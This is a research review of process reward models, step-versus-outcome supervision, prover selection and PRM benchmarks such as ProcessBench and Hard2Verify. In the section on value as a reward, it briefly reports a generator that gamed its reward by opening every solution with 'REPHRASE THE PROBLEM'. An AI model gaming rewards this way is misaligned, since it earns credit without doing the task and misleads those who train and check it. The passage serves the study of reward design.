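Monte Carlo labels record how often a model succeeds after a step. In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) argue that a step reward should instead measure progress, meaning how much the step changes the chance of success, and that this should be measured with a model other than the generator. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) question whether training needs step rewards. They prove that under some conditions final answers contain nearly as much usable information as step rewards, a result that conflicts less with *Rewarding Progress* than it may seem to.

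### Value and progress

Let s be a problem together with the steps written so far, and let a be a possible next step by a generator π. Three quantities matter:

V(s) = the chance that π reaches the right answer from s

Q(s, a) = the chance that π reaches the right answer after adding step a

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

V is the value of the partial solution, Q is the value after the step, and A is the advantage, the formal name for progress. A soft Monte Carlo label estimates Q.

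Suppose that at step 5 of the fraction problem the generator expands the bracket correctly 60% of the time. It succeeds with probability 0.90 after the correct expansion and 0.15 after the bracket error. The value V before the step is therefore 0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.60, so the correct step has an advantage of +0.30 and the error has an advantage of −0.45. Weighted by how often the generator takes each step, the advantages always average to zero, because V is the average of Q over the generator's own steps.

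### Why progress can be a better guide than value

Setlur and colleagues start with beam search, which keeps a fixed number of partial solutions, extends each one in several ways and discards all but the best. In their example, the search keeps two. A step from one partial solution lowers the chance of success by 0.05, and a step from the other raises it by 0.20. Ranking by Q keeps the first step and drops the second. The table shows how this can happen, using their two figures and others invented to fit.

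| Candidate step | Value before | Value after | Advantage | Value after + 0.5 × advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From partial solution 1 | 0.60 | 0.65 | +0.05 | 0.675 |
| From partial solution 1 | 0.60 | 0.55 | −0.05 | 0.525 |
| From partial solution 2 | 0.30 | 0.50 | +0.20 | 0.600 |

By value, the search keeps both steps from partial solution 1. Adding half the advantage saves partial solution 2.

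Ranking by value is reasonable here, since a 0.55 chance of success is better than 0.50. Keeping the other step can still help because two continuations of the same opening will often fail for the same reason, so a beam with different openings is more likely to contain at least one success. The benefit should shrink as the beam grows, and Setlur and colleagues accept that value ranking does no harm when the beam is unlimited.

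In reinforcement learning, value has a worse flaw as a reward, because it rewards steps that achieve nothing. If a strong model solves a problem 98% of the time, a line that restates the problem has a value of 0.98 but an advantage of 0. When Setlur and colleagues rewarded a generator with a strong model's values, it learned to begin every solution with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM". In one example, it then gave the number of ways to choose four people from 25 as 104,005 instead of 12,650.

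### Why the generator's own advantage adds nothing

Measuring progress with the generator itself is pointless in reinforcement learning, at least if the advantages are exact, even though it is the obvious method.

The standard method, policy gradient, makes each step more likely in proportion to the reward credited to it. With outcome rewards alone, the expected update is

g = the sum over steps of E[∇log π(a | s) × Q(s, a)]

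where ∇log π(a | s) is the direction in which to change the model's parameters to make step a more likely. Setlur and colleagues replace Q with an "effective reward", Q + αA, where α sets the weight on progress. If A is the generator's own advantage, then

Q + αA = (1 + α)Q − αV

V(s) does not depend on which step the generator takes next, so it contributes V(s) times the sum over a of π(a | s) ∇log π(a | s) to the expected update. That sum equals the sum of ∇π(a | s), which is the gradient of the total probability of all steps. The total is always 1, so its gradient is zero and the V term drops out. The remaining update is (1 + α)g, which has the same direction as before but is larger, as if the learning rate were higher.

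The argument covers only the average over many samples. Real training uses few samples, and a good estimate of the generator's own advantage can make the updates less noisy. The argument also doesn't apply to beam search, where subtracting V changes the ranking of partial solutions.

### Choosing a prover

Setlur and colleagues therefore measure progress with a separate model, the prover. The reward for a step is the change it makes to the prover's success rate at finishing the generator's partial solution. Not every prover is useful, as an example with invented numbers for step 5 shows.

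| Prover | Before the step | After the correct step | After the bracket error | Step rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost always succeeds | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0 and 0 |
| Never succeeds | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Sometimes succeeds | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.05 | +0.25 and −0.25 |

The very capable prover repairs the bracket error, and the very weak one can't use the correct step. Each prover's success rate is therefore about the same after either step, so the generator learns only from the final answer. The prover whose success rate moves from 0.30 to 0.55 gives a clear signal.

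One way to get a suitable prover is to give the generator itself K attempts and count a success if any is right. The prover's chance of success is then 1 − (1 − Q)^K, the same formula as for hard Monte Carlo labels. The effect of K depends heavily on how good the generator is.

| Generator's own chance, before and after a good step | Progress with one attempt | Best of 4 | Best of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
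| Hard problem, 0.02 to 0.06 | +0.04 | +0.14 | +0.39 |
| Easier problem, 0.50 to 0.80 | +0.30 | +0.06 | 0.00 |

Extra attempts magnify small differences between steps on problems that the generator rarely solves, but erase them on problems that it often solves. A weak generator should therefore benefit from a stronger prover, while a strong generator may do best with a prover no better than itself.

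### What the improvement theorem supports

Setlur and colleagues call a prover complementary if its advantages separate the generator's steps without contradicting the generator's own advantages too badly. They offer a theorem about a single small update with exact values. Writing A_μ for the prover's advantage and A_π for the generator's, they give the rise in the generator's chance of success as at least a constant times

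Var[A_μ] + E[A_μ × A_π]

where the variance and the average run over the steps the generator might take. The variance is large when the prover separates those steps. The product is negative when the two models disagree about which steps help. (The last two lines of the proof have a minus sign before the product, but the line above them and the explanation in the main text both need a plus.)

The proof also has a more serious sign error. Its inequalities bound the improvement by the average prover advantage under the old generator minus the average under the new one, but the next line reverses the subtraction. The bound doesn't follow without that reversal, and it fails in simple cases. For example, if the generator's chance of success is equally low after every possible step, choosing a different step can't immediately improve its accuracy, however much the prover's scores vary.

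For a small update with α = 1, a direct calculation gives an improvement roughly proportional to

Var[A_π] + E[A_μ × A_π]

Outcome rewards alone provide the variance term, so the prover adds only the product of its advantages and the generator's. This product is large when the prover's advantages vary widely and agree with the generator's, so the practical advice about choosing provers mostly still holds. The argument that a prover helps on nearly hopeless problems is weaker, because any benefit there would have to build up over several updates.

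The corrected version still explains how a weaker prover can help a stronger generator. Suppose a strong generator takes a correct step and a wrong step equally often and usually repairs the wrong one, so its chance of success is 0.95 after the correct step and 0.93 after the wrong one. Its advantages are then ±0.01. A weaker model that rarely repairs mistakes might have chances of 0.60 and 0.10, giving advantages of ±0.25. The variance term is 0.0001, while the product of the two models' advantages is 0.0025, which is 25 times as large. The generator doesn't imitate the prover's solutions, so the prover's ability needn't limit what the generator can learn.

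### Experiments with process advantage verifiers

The cleanest test is a toy problem in which a small network writes a sequence of ten tokens and earns a reward only if it contains a hidden sequence of five. Setlur and colleagues gave the network nearly exact step rewards from artificial provers whose strength they could set with one number. They had first trained the network on samples of strength 5. With a prover of strength 10, it reached 100% accuracy in 350 updates, while outcome rewards alone were ineffective. Only provers with strengths from about 8 to 15 helped.

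For mathematics, the prover's chance of success has to be estimated. Setlur and colleagues trained process advantage verifiers (PAVs), which are PRMs that predict the prover's progress at each step. The generators were Google's Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, fine-tuned on MATH. All the PAVs started from the 9-billion-parameter model, so their size stayed fixed while the generator's varied. For each generator, the team collected over 300,000 partial solutions and estimated the success rate of each from about 20 completions.

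Beam search with PAVs was 8 to 10% more accurate than best-of-N with an ORM for the same amount of computation. The reported savings in computation are inconsistent. The abstract gives a factor of 1.5 to 5, but the results section gives a factor of 10 for the two smaller generators and 5 for the largest, compared with choosing the best of 128 solutions with an ORM.

Part of this gain comes from searching step by step, regardless of the scorer. With the 9-billion-parameter generator, using the PAV only to rank finished solutions improved on the ORM by about 4%. Beam search with the PAV was eight times as efficient as beam search with values alone, which is better evidence for rewarding progress.

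The results by prover strength partly follow the theory.

| Generator | Use | Provers compared | Best prover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | Beam search | Best of K attempts, K up to 32 | Best of 4 |
| 2B | Beam search | 2B, 9B and 27B | 9B |
| 9B | Beam search | 2B, 9B and 27B | 27B |
| 27B | Beam search | 2B, 9B and 27B | 9B |
| 2B and 9B | Reinforcement learning | 2B and 9B | 2B for both |

In beam search, the smaller generators did best with a stronger prover, while the largest did better with a weaker prover than with itself as the prover. No prover above 27 billion parameters was available, so we don't know whether a stronger one would have helped the largest generator. The 9-billion-parameter generator did best with the strongest prover in beam search but with the weakest in reinforcement learning, so apparently no simple rule matches provers to generators by size.

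The reinforcement learning runs compared PAV rewards plus outcome rewards with outcome rewards alone. Adding PAV rewards raised final accuracy by more than 7% for both generators, and training matched the accuracy of outcome-only training about six times faster. The provers stayed fixed, and within a few updates they were weaker than the generators they were used to train. PAV training also produced more varied solutions. With 64 or more attempts, the 2-billion-parameter generator trained only on outcomes solved fewer problems than it had before reinforcement learning, but the PAV version did not.

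These gains are substantial, but they come from one model family and one problem set, and solutions in the reinforcement learning runs were limited to 512 tokens. Reasoning models write much longer solutions and often correct their own mistakes. If used as provers, they might succeed from almost any partial solution to a MATH problem and so provide almost no signal about individual steps.

Errors in a learned scorer also matter more in long solutions. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, show that exact values can exponentially reduce the computation needed for sampling. For instance, if a solution has 30 steps and the generator gets each right half the time, finding a correct solution by sampling whole solutions takes about a billion attempts, while a perfect check after each step reduces this to about 60 sampled steps. But small errors can accumulate.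 In one of their examples, a scorer overrates one of two equally good tokens by a factor of 1 + ε, and the output drifts from the intended mixture by an amount that grows with ε√H, where H is the length. A 1% error becomes serious at around 10,000 tokens. Every output in that example is still valid, so the error harms variety but not correctness. A scorer that reacts one step late is worse, because it can't help choose the current step. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* proposes letting the generator backtrack, so that late information is still useful.

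### When final answers are nearly enough

Jia and colleagues analyse training from a fixed set of finished solutions. One version of the data gives a reward for each step, and the other gives only the total reward for each solution. Intuitively, the totals should be much harder to learn from.

Their method fills in the missing step rewards. From a set R of candidate reward functions, it picks the one whose step rewards come closest to adding up to the observed totals, and it passes those rewards to any algorithm that needs them. With n solutions of H steps each, the error in estimating how well a new generator would do is at most about

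H^(3/2) × √(C × log|R| / n)

To keep the error below a fixed level, n must grow in proportion to H³ × C × log|R|. Methods given the true step rewards also need data in proportion to C in the worst case. Learning from outcomes therefore needs no more data than learning from step rewards, up to polynomial factors in the length of the solution.

C measures coverage, or how well the existing solutions represent what the new generator will do. It is the largest ratio of how often the new generator takes a given step in a given situation to how often that happens in the data. Suppose a solution involves ten choices between two methods. The data contain each method half the time, and the new generator always picks the first. If a situation is just the step number, the ratio is 1 / 0.5 = 2. The ratio for whole solutions is 2^10 = 1,024. Under the theorem, learning from totals depends on the ratio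 for single steps, whereas researchers had expected it to depend on the ratio for whole solutions.

The difficulty in the proof is that errors could cancel. A fitted reward might be 0.3 too high on one step and 0.3 too low on another, and the total would still be right. But if many openings lead to the same situation and many endings follow it, the errors have to cancel in every combination, which is possible only if the error is nearly the same for all openings and nearly the same for all endings.

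Language models fit this picture poorly because their situation is usually the entire text so far, so two different openings never lead to the same situation. By the tenth choice in the example, the ratio for a single step is also 1,024. Jia and colleagues acknowledge, when they discuss a related training method, that the two kinds of coverage are essentially the same for models that add tokens to a text. The theorem still holds for these models, but it gives the same very large bound for both kinds of supervision, so it offers little reassurance about training on final answers.

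### What the theorem leaves out

The polynomial factors can matter a lot when labelled data is limited. For a ten-step solution, H³ is 1,000, which is too large to ignore with a budget of 75,000 labelled solutions. But the bound is a worst case, and the actual factor may be much smaller.

The theorem also assumes that the data has already been collected, whereas in reinforcement learning the generator has to find good solutions itself. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia et al., 2025) extends the analysis to this case. When coverage is favourable, outcome rewards need at most about H times as many attempts as step rewards. But the equivalence is not universal. The paper also constructs problems with only two steps and d reward parameters, where the number of attempts needed grows as d² with step rewards and exponentially in d with outcome rewards.

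Even when the data contain enough information to learn from, using it may take a lot of computation. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, study a simplified language model that starts from a base model. They find that careful exploration can keep the number of reward labels small even if the base model rarely writes a good solution. The number of samples the algorithm must draw still grows as good solutions become rarer, up to a limit that depends on how strongly training penalizes moving away from the base model. Under further assumptions, exploring step by step makes the amount of computation depend on how rare good tokens are, rather than how rare whole solutions are.

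### Whether the two papers conflict

Jia and colleagues prove that the advantage of any policy, good or bad, is a valid step reward, meaning that the generator with the highest total advantage is also the best at reaching right answers. They agree with the other paper about values, and construct a problem in which using values as rewards leads to a policy that falls short of the best by at least a third of the maximum reward.

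They seem to disagree about provers, since Setlur and colleagues find that only some work. The explanation is in how advantages add up. Each one is the prover's chance of success after a step minus its chance before, so over a whole solution everything in between cancels:

A_μ(step 1) + … + A_μ(step H) = outcome − V_μ(problem)

The total is the outcome, 1 or 0, minus V_μ(problem), the prover's chance of success at the start, which the generator can't affect. With a prover that starts at 0.30, a right answer gets a total of 0.70 and a wrong one gets −0.30. With a prover that starts at 0.98, the totals are 0.02 and −0.98. The gap between right and wrong answers is 1 in both cases, so the choice of prover doesn't change which final generator is best.

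Provers differ in when they give reward. A prover that almost always succeeds gives almost no reward before the final answer, so it is effectively an outcome reward. A complementary prover gives much of the reward at the steps that matter. This timing changes the update because Setlur and colleagues credit each step only with its own progress. If they also credited each step with all later progress, exact advantages from any prover would give the same expected update direction as outcome rewards, for the same reason that V dropped out earlier.

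The papers are compatible. Jia and colleagues show that outcomes contain the necessary information when coverage is good, and Setlur and colleagues show that a particular training method finds good solutions sooner with the right step rewards. Jia and colleagues think any practical advantage of step supervision probably reflects the limits of current algorithms. If they're right, better methods for learning from outcomes could reduce that advantage.

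### How the base model's ability changes the answer

In *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026) connect the value of step rewards to the base model. They study a simplified language model that must produce a single correct sequence of N tokens, each with k options. If the base model already produces this sequence with probability p, the number of outcome rewards needed grows roughly as 1/p, which is manageable when p = 0.1. If the model does no better than guessing, p is k^−N, and with 20 tokens and 10 options, outcome training would need on the order of 10^20 attempts.

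A reward after each token avoids this, because the generator can find the tokens one at a time. In the same example, the worst case is on the order of 20 × 10 = 200 checks, ignoring a factor that depends on how clearly the problem distinguishes right tokens from wrong ones. In the paper's simulation, problems with an initial success rate near zero stayed at zero under outcome training but improved with step rewards. In this theory, step rewards matter most on problems the generator almost never solves, and outcome rewards are enough on problems it solves fairly often.

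However, the proof assumes perfect step rewards. On a problem that the generator never solves, Monte Carlo labels from the same generator would be zero at every step. Useful labels would have to come from people, a capable judge or a stronger prover, so a weak generator may depend on these outside sources for the problems where it most needs step labels.

Outcome training can fail for reasons other than a low pass rate. Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026) prove in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* that, in their model, outcome training makes a step more common only if taking it raises the chance of eventual success. A weak generator may be unable to build on a correct step, in which case training discourages that step.

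The simplest example has two steps, and at each one the generator picks method 1 or method 2. Using method 1 twice always gives the right answer, using method 2 twice gives the right answer for half the problems, and mixing the methods always fails. Let p be the chance that the base model picks method 1 at each step. The base model succeeds with probability p after starting with method 1 and with probability (1 − p)/2 after starting with method 2, so method 1 is the better first step only if p is above 1/3. In that case, training reaches 100% accuracy. If p is below 1/3, training settles on method 2 and reaches only 50%.

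The initial pass rate isn't enough to predict which will happen. It equals p² + (1 − p)²/2, which is about 34% for both p = 0.25 and p = 0.40. The two base models look equally capable by their final answers, but at p = 0.25 most of the successes come from method 2. Step labels that marked method 1 as correct would push both models toward method 1.

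## Tests of finding the first wrong step

Theoretical work on step rewards mostly assumes that step scores are accurate, but in practice a model has to produce them. Its ability to judge steps could come from training on step labels or from general mathematical ability. ProcessBench lets us compare the two because it can be used to test ordinary language models as well as PRMs. In 2025, reasoning models with no reported PRM training scored higher on it than the best specialised PRMs. Smaller models still improved a lot when trained on step labels.

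### Judging steps without PRM training

*Is PRM Necessary?* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared PRMs with general models prompted to name the first wrong step. The general models included DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two reasoning models that learned through reinforcement learning to write long solutions, often checking and revising their work as they go.

| Model | Training on step labels | GSM8K | Omni-MATH | Average F1 |
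|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini (OpenAI) | Not disclosed | 93.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |
| QwQ-32B | None reported | 90.2 | 77.0 | 83.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | None reported | 89.3 | 76.0 | 83.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Yes | 87.3 | 71.1 | 78.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | None reported | 84.7 | 69.3 | 76.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Yes | 82.4 | 66.3 | 73.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | None reported | 65.6 | 38.3 | 49.3 |

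These models are old, but the comparison is still evidence about where the skill comes from. QwQ-32B has less than half as many parameters as the larger PRM, so size doesn't explain its lead. Size could explain part of DeepSeek-R1's lead, because that model has 671 billion parameters, although it uses only about 37 billion for each token.

The models also differ in how much computation they use for each judgement. The Qwen PRM scores all the steps in one pass without writing any text, while a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens first. When Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, raised the reasoning effort of gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, from its lowest setting to its highest, its F1 at judging steps rose from 61.5 to 74.6. The reasoning models' five-point lead over the 72-billion-parameter PRM might therefore disappear if both used the same amount of computation.

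R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, at 76.7, and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, at 49.3, make a closer comparison because they share a base model. The first learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning, and the second had ordinary chat training. The first is 27 points better at finding errors, with no step labels involved. It also writes more before it answers, but the chat model had some extra computation too. Its score comes from a majority vote over eight answers, which Zheng and colleagues took for each open model.

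A model that solves problems well can still be poor at finding the first wrong step. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which specialises in mathematics, scored 19.9, while the general chat model of the same size scored 32.6. The mathematics model accepted every correct GSM8K solution but caught only 15.5% of the flawed ones. After training on PRM800K, it scored 56.5. As with GPT-4, the labels probably improved its ability to check solutions more than its knowledge of mathematics.

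PRMs can learn some of the ability to find errors from data outside mathematics. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) trained a PRM on synthetic symbolic reasoning with no mathematical derivations. Its average F1 on ProcessBench rose from 4.1 to 10.0 with 5,000 training examples and to 19.2 with 20,000, which is still far too low to be useful.

### Whether solving ability helps judging

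Feng and colleagues also had four models solve the ProcessBench problems, then checked whether each model judged solutions better when it could solve the problem itself. The percentages below are calculated from their counts over all 3,400 test cases.

| Model | Correct judgements on problems it solved | Correct judgements on problems it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 73% | 31% |
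| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 78% | 61% |
| QwQ-32B | 83% | 72% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82% | 69% |

The association is statistically significant for every model, and Feng and colleagues conclude that the two skills are intrinsically linked. The counts alone can't establish this, because harder problems are harder both to solve and to judge. On Omni-MATH alone, where the problems are closer in difficulty, DeepSeek-R1's figures are 75% and 67%, a smaller gap than in the pooled data.

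The 42-point gap for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct probably has another cause as well. This model accepts more than 90% of correct solutions and misses most errors, so its judgments are more accurate on problems where more of the solutions are correct. These tend to be easy problems, which the model can also solve. Some of the gap would therefore appear even if being able to solve a problem did not help the model judge solutions to it.

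More surprisingly, the two strongest models correctly judged about 70% of solutions to problems they had failed to solve (right-hand column). A PRM may not need to be able to solve a problem to find the mistake in an attempted solution.

A training experiment gives better evidence of a link because it follows one model over time. Feng and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B by reinforcement learning on about 17,000 problems, rewarding only final answers. Its accuracy and ProcessBench F1 rose together on all four problem sets. On GSM8K and MATH, F1 rose steeply in the first 80 updates, while accuracy improved more gradually.

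The paper interprets the early rise as a sign that the model learns to recognise valid reasoning before it can produce it. That may be so, but a base model has had no training in following instructions, so some of the early gain could come from learning to answer in the requested form. A second run with rewards for a non-mathematical task would have helped separate these explanations.

In another test, each model had its own solution to the problem as a reference when judging. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct improved most. The second column comes from the counts in the earlier experiment.

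| Problem set | Share of problems it solved | F1 without its own solution | F1 with its own solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 95% | 59.8 | 83.2 |
| MATH | 80% | 49.0 | 64.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 43% | 35.9 | 49.8 |
| Omni-MATH | 40% | 35.7 | 37.4 |

The paper reports an average of 63.9 for the last column, but the four scores average 58.75. The gain over the starting average of 45.1 is therefore about 13.7 points, not the reported 18.8.

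The gain is largest where the model usually solves the problem and is close to zero on Omni-MATH. We would expect this if the model checks the given solution against its own, which helps only when its own is right. This is more direct evidence than the counts that solving a problem helps a model judge solutions to it, because the problems and the solutions being judged stay the same.

The reference raised R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's score by less than three points and slightly lowered the scores of QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Feng and colleagues think reinforcement learning has already taught these models the skill. A simpler possibility is that a reasoning model already works through the problem while judging, so a second copy of its solution adds little and may mislead it if the solution is wrong.

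### PRMs that reason before they judge

A generative PRM combines written reasoning with training on step labels. *GenPRM* is the most useful example because it was trained at three sizes. For each step, the model writes an analysis and a short Python program to check the step, runs the program, and then outputs yes or no. On step 5 of the fraction problem, the program might expand 2(3x − 7) and return 6x − 14, which would reveal the bracket error.

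The training set has only 23,000 examples, all from MATH training problems. The labels begin as Monte Carlo estimates, but the rule compares the success rate after a step with the rate before it:

P = success rate after the step / success rate before the step

A step counts as correct if P is at least 0.8. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that the bracket error cuts the chance of success from 0.60 to 0.15. P is 0.25, so the new rule marks the step wrong. The usual hard rule would mark it correct, because at least one of 64 completions would almost certainly reach the right answer. The authors then apply consensus filtering, which removes about half of the solutions.

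The new rule raised the average F1 from 73.2 with hard labels to 75.2. Written reasoning made a much bigger difference. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the same labels to answer immediately scored 60.0, about 15 points lower. Most of that 15-point gain came from the analysis in words, and running code added about one point.

The benefit of PRM training seems to depend heavily on model size. GenPRM starts from models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and Feng and colleagues tested two of these distilled models without further training.

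| Parameters | Starting model, no PRM training | GenPRM, one check | GenPRM, vote over eight checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | Not reported | 57.3 | 63.4 |
| 7 billion | 53.0 | 75.2 | 80.5 |
| 32 billion | 76.7 | 77.6 | 82.6 |

PRM training added 22 points at 7 billion parameters and less than one at 32 billion. This is some of the clearest evidence that step-level training helps weaker models more, but the comparison combines results from two papers that used different prompts, and two model sizes are too few to establish a trend.

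GenPRM is trained to imitate analyses written by QwQ-32B, which itself scores 83.7. The 7-billion-parameter model had more to gain from this training than the 32-billion-parameter one, which was already close to QwQ-32B's level. So the 22 points may come as much from QwQ-32B's stronger reasoning as from the step labels.

ThinkPRM, another generative PRM from 2025, writes out its reasoning and needs far fewer step labels than PRMs that score steps directly, according to *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (2026). StepWiser, also from 2025, trains such a judge by reinforcement learning, so that it learns from its own checks instead of copying another model's.

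For PRMs that score steps without generating text, labels still seem to matter a lot. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* improved on an ordinary PRM by 9.2% on ProcessBench by adding final-answer labels to its step labels. The Qwen PRM, which had far more step supervision, did best overall, and the authors conclude that step annotations remain particularly important for this test.

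### Why best-of-N can mislead

Best-of-N accuracy can hide poor error-finding. As mentioned earlier, Zhang and colleagues found that it reversed their ranking of three sources of step labels.

| Source of labels | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Judge | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People | 64.9% | 56.5 |

A developer who looked only at the best-of-8 scores could not tell that one of these PRMs is 16 points better than another at finding errors.

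The team's outcome reward model shows even more clearly that a model can be good at picking out right answers but poor at locating mistakes. With 72 billion parameters, it scored 68.9% on best-of-8, almost the same as the 69.3% of the PRM of that size. On ProcessBench, where the team had it score each partial solution separately, it got an F1 of 38.9, compared with the PRM's 78.3.

Best-of-N evaluation checks only the final answer, so it misses errors in the steps before it. ProcessBench contains 521 solutions that reach the correct answer despite a wrong step, and Zhang and colleagues tested how often eleven PRMs located the error in them. The rates ranged from 3.8% for the PRM trained on Math-Shepherd labels to 58.1% for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B. Only the two PRMs that Zhang's team released scored above 50%.

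These rates give the four problem sets equal weight, so the seven solutions from GSM8K count as much as the 259 from Omni-MATH. If every solution counts equally instead, the best PRM's rate is about 66% and the worst PRM's stays just under 4%.

Some PRMs also work largely as outcome reward models, scoring a solution mainly on its final answer. Best-of-N usually ranks solutions by the product or the minimum of the step scores, so the lowest score has the most influence. For four of the open PRMs that Zhang and colleagues examined, the lowest score fell on the last step in more than 40% of solutions.

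Zhang and colleagues blame developers for tuning PRMs to do well on best-of-N, but the training labels may be just as important. For at least three of the four PRMs, those labels were based on whether solutions eventually succeed, and a model trained to predict success is likely to give its lowest score at the point where a wrong answer appears.

Mistaken approval also limits best-of-N itself. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, consider a scorer that only accepts or rejects whole solutions. If a share p of the samples is right, and the scorer accepts every right solution and a share α of the wrong ones, then with very many samples the chance of selecting a right solution approaches

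p / (p + (1 − p)α)

With p = 0.1 and α = 0.1, the limit is 53%, and further sampling can't raise it. Agrawal and colleagues say that mistaken rejection, by contrast, only slows progress towards the limit. That holds if the scorer never accepts a wrong solution. If it makes both mistakes, rejecting right solutions also lowers the limit, because p in the formula shrinks to the share of samples that are right and accepted, while the share that are wrong and accepted stays the same. If the scorer in the example also rejects half of the right solutions, the limit falls to 36%.

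### PRMBench and newer PRMs

PRMBench, released in 2025, tests how well a model judges every step of a solution, instead of only the first error. Song and colleagues built it by having a language model insert mistakes into correct solutions from PRM800K. The score is the average of two F1 scores, one for flawed reasoning and one for correct reasoning.

On this test, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B accepted 95% of the right steps but caught only 31% of the wrong ones. Agrawal and colleagues trace this leniency to the training data, since 73% of the step labels in PRM800K are positive. Their remedy, PRISM, trains the PRM to score a right continuation higher than a wrong continuation of the same opening. With PRISM, the PRM accepted 47.1% of wrong steps, down from 69.3%, but rejected 12.7% of right steps, up from 4.3%.

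Skewed labels can't fully explain the leniency, because general models with no PRM training are often lenient too. Not all PRMs are lenient, either. In the same comparison, the 7-billion-parameter GenPRM caught 74% of the wrong steps but rejected almost half of the right ones.

*GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the newest scores on both tests. Its PRM judges each step using the rest of the solution and its own verdicts on the earlier steps. Later text can expose an earlier mistake. In the fraction problem, for example, substituting x = 7 into the fraction and getting 7/14 shows that an earlier step is wrong.

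| Model | PRMBench | ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPRM, 14 billion parameters | 74.6 | 75.8 |
| GPRM, 4 billion parameters | 73.9 | 74.3 |
| GenPRM, 7 billion parameters | 67.4 | 74.3 |
| o1-mini | 68.8 | 87.9 |

An early version of the smaller GPRM scored 16 points lower on ProcessBench without the later steps. But the method needs a finished solution, so the system must complete every candidate before it can guide a search step by step. This raised the number of tokens by 72%.

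The GPRM and PRISM results on PRMBench may be inflated because both models were trained on PRM800K, and PRMBench consists of altered PRM800K solutions. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* leaves such models out of its PRMBench comparison for this reason. The overlap probably explains little of GPRM's score, since the training stage that used PRM800K added only one point. But the earlier stage used mistakes that a language model had inserted deliberately, and PRMBench's mistakes were made the same way. On ProcessBench, where the errors arose naturally, GPRM scores well below o1-mini and QwQ-32B.

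Scores from different papers are hard to compare. The GPRM paper reports a PRMBench score of 67.4 for the 7-billion-parameter GenPRM, while Agrawal and colleagues report 50.5. If test conditions can change one model's score by about 17 points, a lead of two or three points between models tested in different papers means very little.

### Errors in olympiad proofs

ProcessBench has become too easy in one respect, because its solutions come from models from 2024 or earlier and mostly end in a short answer. Pandit and colleagues built Hard2Verify from 80 recent olympiad problems, most of which ask for a proof or another open-ended response. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the 200 solutions, and mathematicians spent more than 500 hours labelling all 1,860 steps. They marked a step as incorrect if it was wrong, poorly justified or dependent on an earlier mistake.

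The table gives the F1 for finding the first error, calculated as on ProcessBench.

| Model | ProcessBench | Hard2Verify |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Not reported | 69.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83.5 | 45.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.3 | 37.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | Not reported | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 73.5 | 32.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 61.2 | 16.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 58.0 | 2.5 |

All 29 models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, so these scores are weak evidence of what the best models can do at the end of 2026. They are more useful for judging whether step labels help. The larger Qwen PRM scored more than twice as high as Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the chat model that helped label its training data. But Qwen3-14B, a newer reasoning model with a fifth of the parameters and no PRM training, scored the same as that PRM. Step labels gave the older models an advantage, which better general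 training matched within about a year.

Pandit and colleagues describe the PRMs as worse than random guessing, which they say would score 50. That figure makes sense for yes-or-no judgements, but not for finding one step among about nine. Reporting no error half the time and otherwise picking a step at random would give an F1 of about 10. Four of the six PRMs scored between 26 and 37, well above that, while the two from the Skywork series scored about 8.

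The weaker general models failed by approving nearly everything. Towards the bottom of Pandit and colleagues' ranking, models caught almost none of the wrong steps and accepted nearly all of the right ones. The ranking roughly followed the models' ability to solve very hard problems, so Pandit and colleagues suggest that a verifier needs some minimum level of solving ability. This fits the results of Feng and colleagues, although newer and larger models tend to be better at both solving and verifying for many reasons.

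The study also reports that models verify their own solutions more successfully than they write them, and the authors hope that a verifier needn't be as capable as the generator. The comparison sets a low bar, because a model can match its writing accuracy by approving every step. If 60% of its steps are right, it will have judged 60% correctly, and any real ability to catch errors would raise that figure.

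Asking models to judge every step, then taking the first step marked wrong, raised GPT-5's F1 from 69.7 to 75.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 52.5 to 62.8, but it made several weaker models worse. Repeated sampling was less useful than it had been for GenPRM. Voting over up to 16 quick judgements from gpt-oss-20B was hardly better than using one, though longer reasoning helped that model a lot. Voting can't fix a mistake the model makes every time, and such mistakes are probably more common on olympiad proofs.

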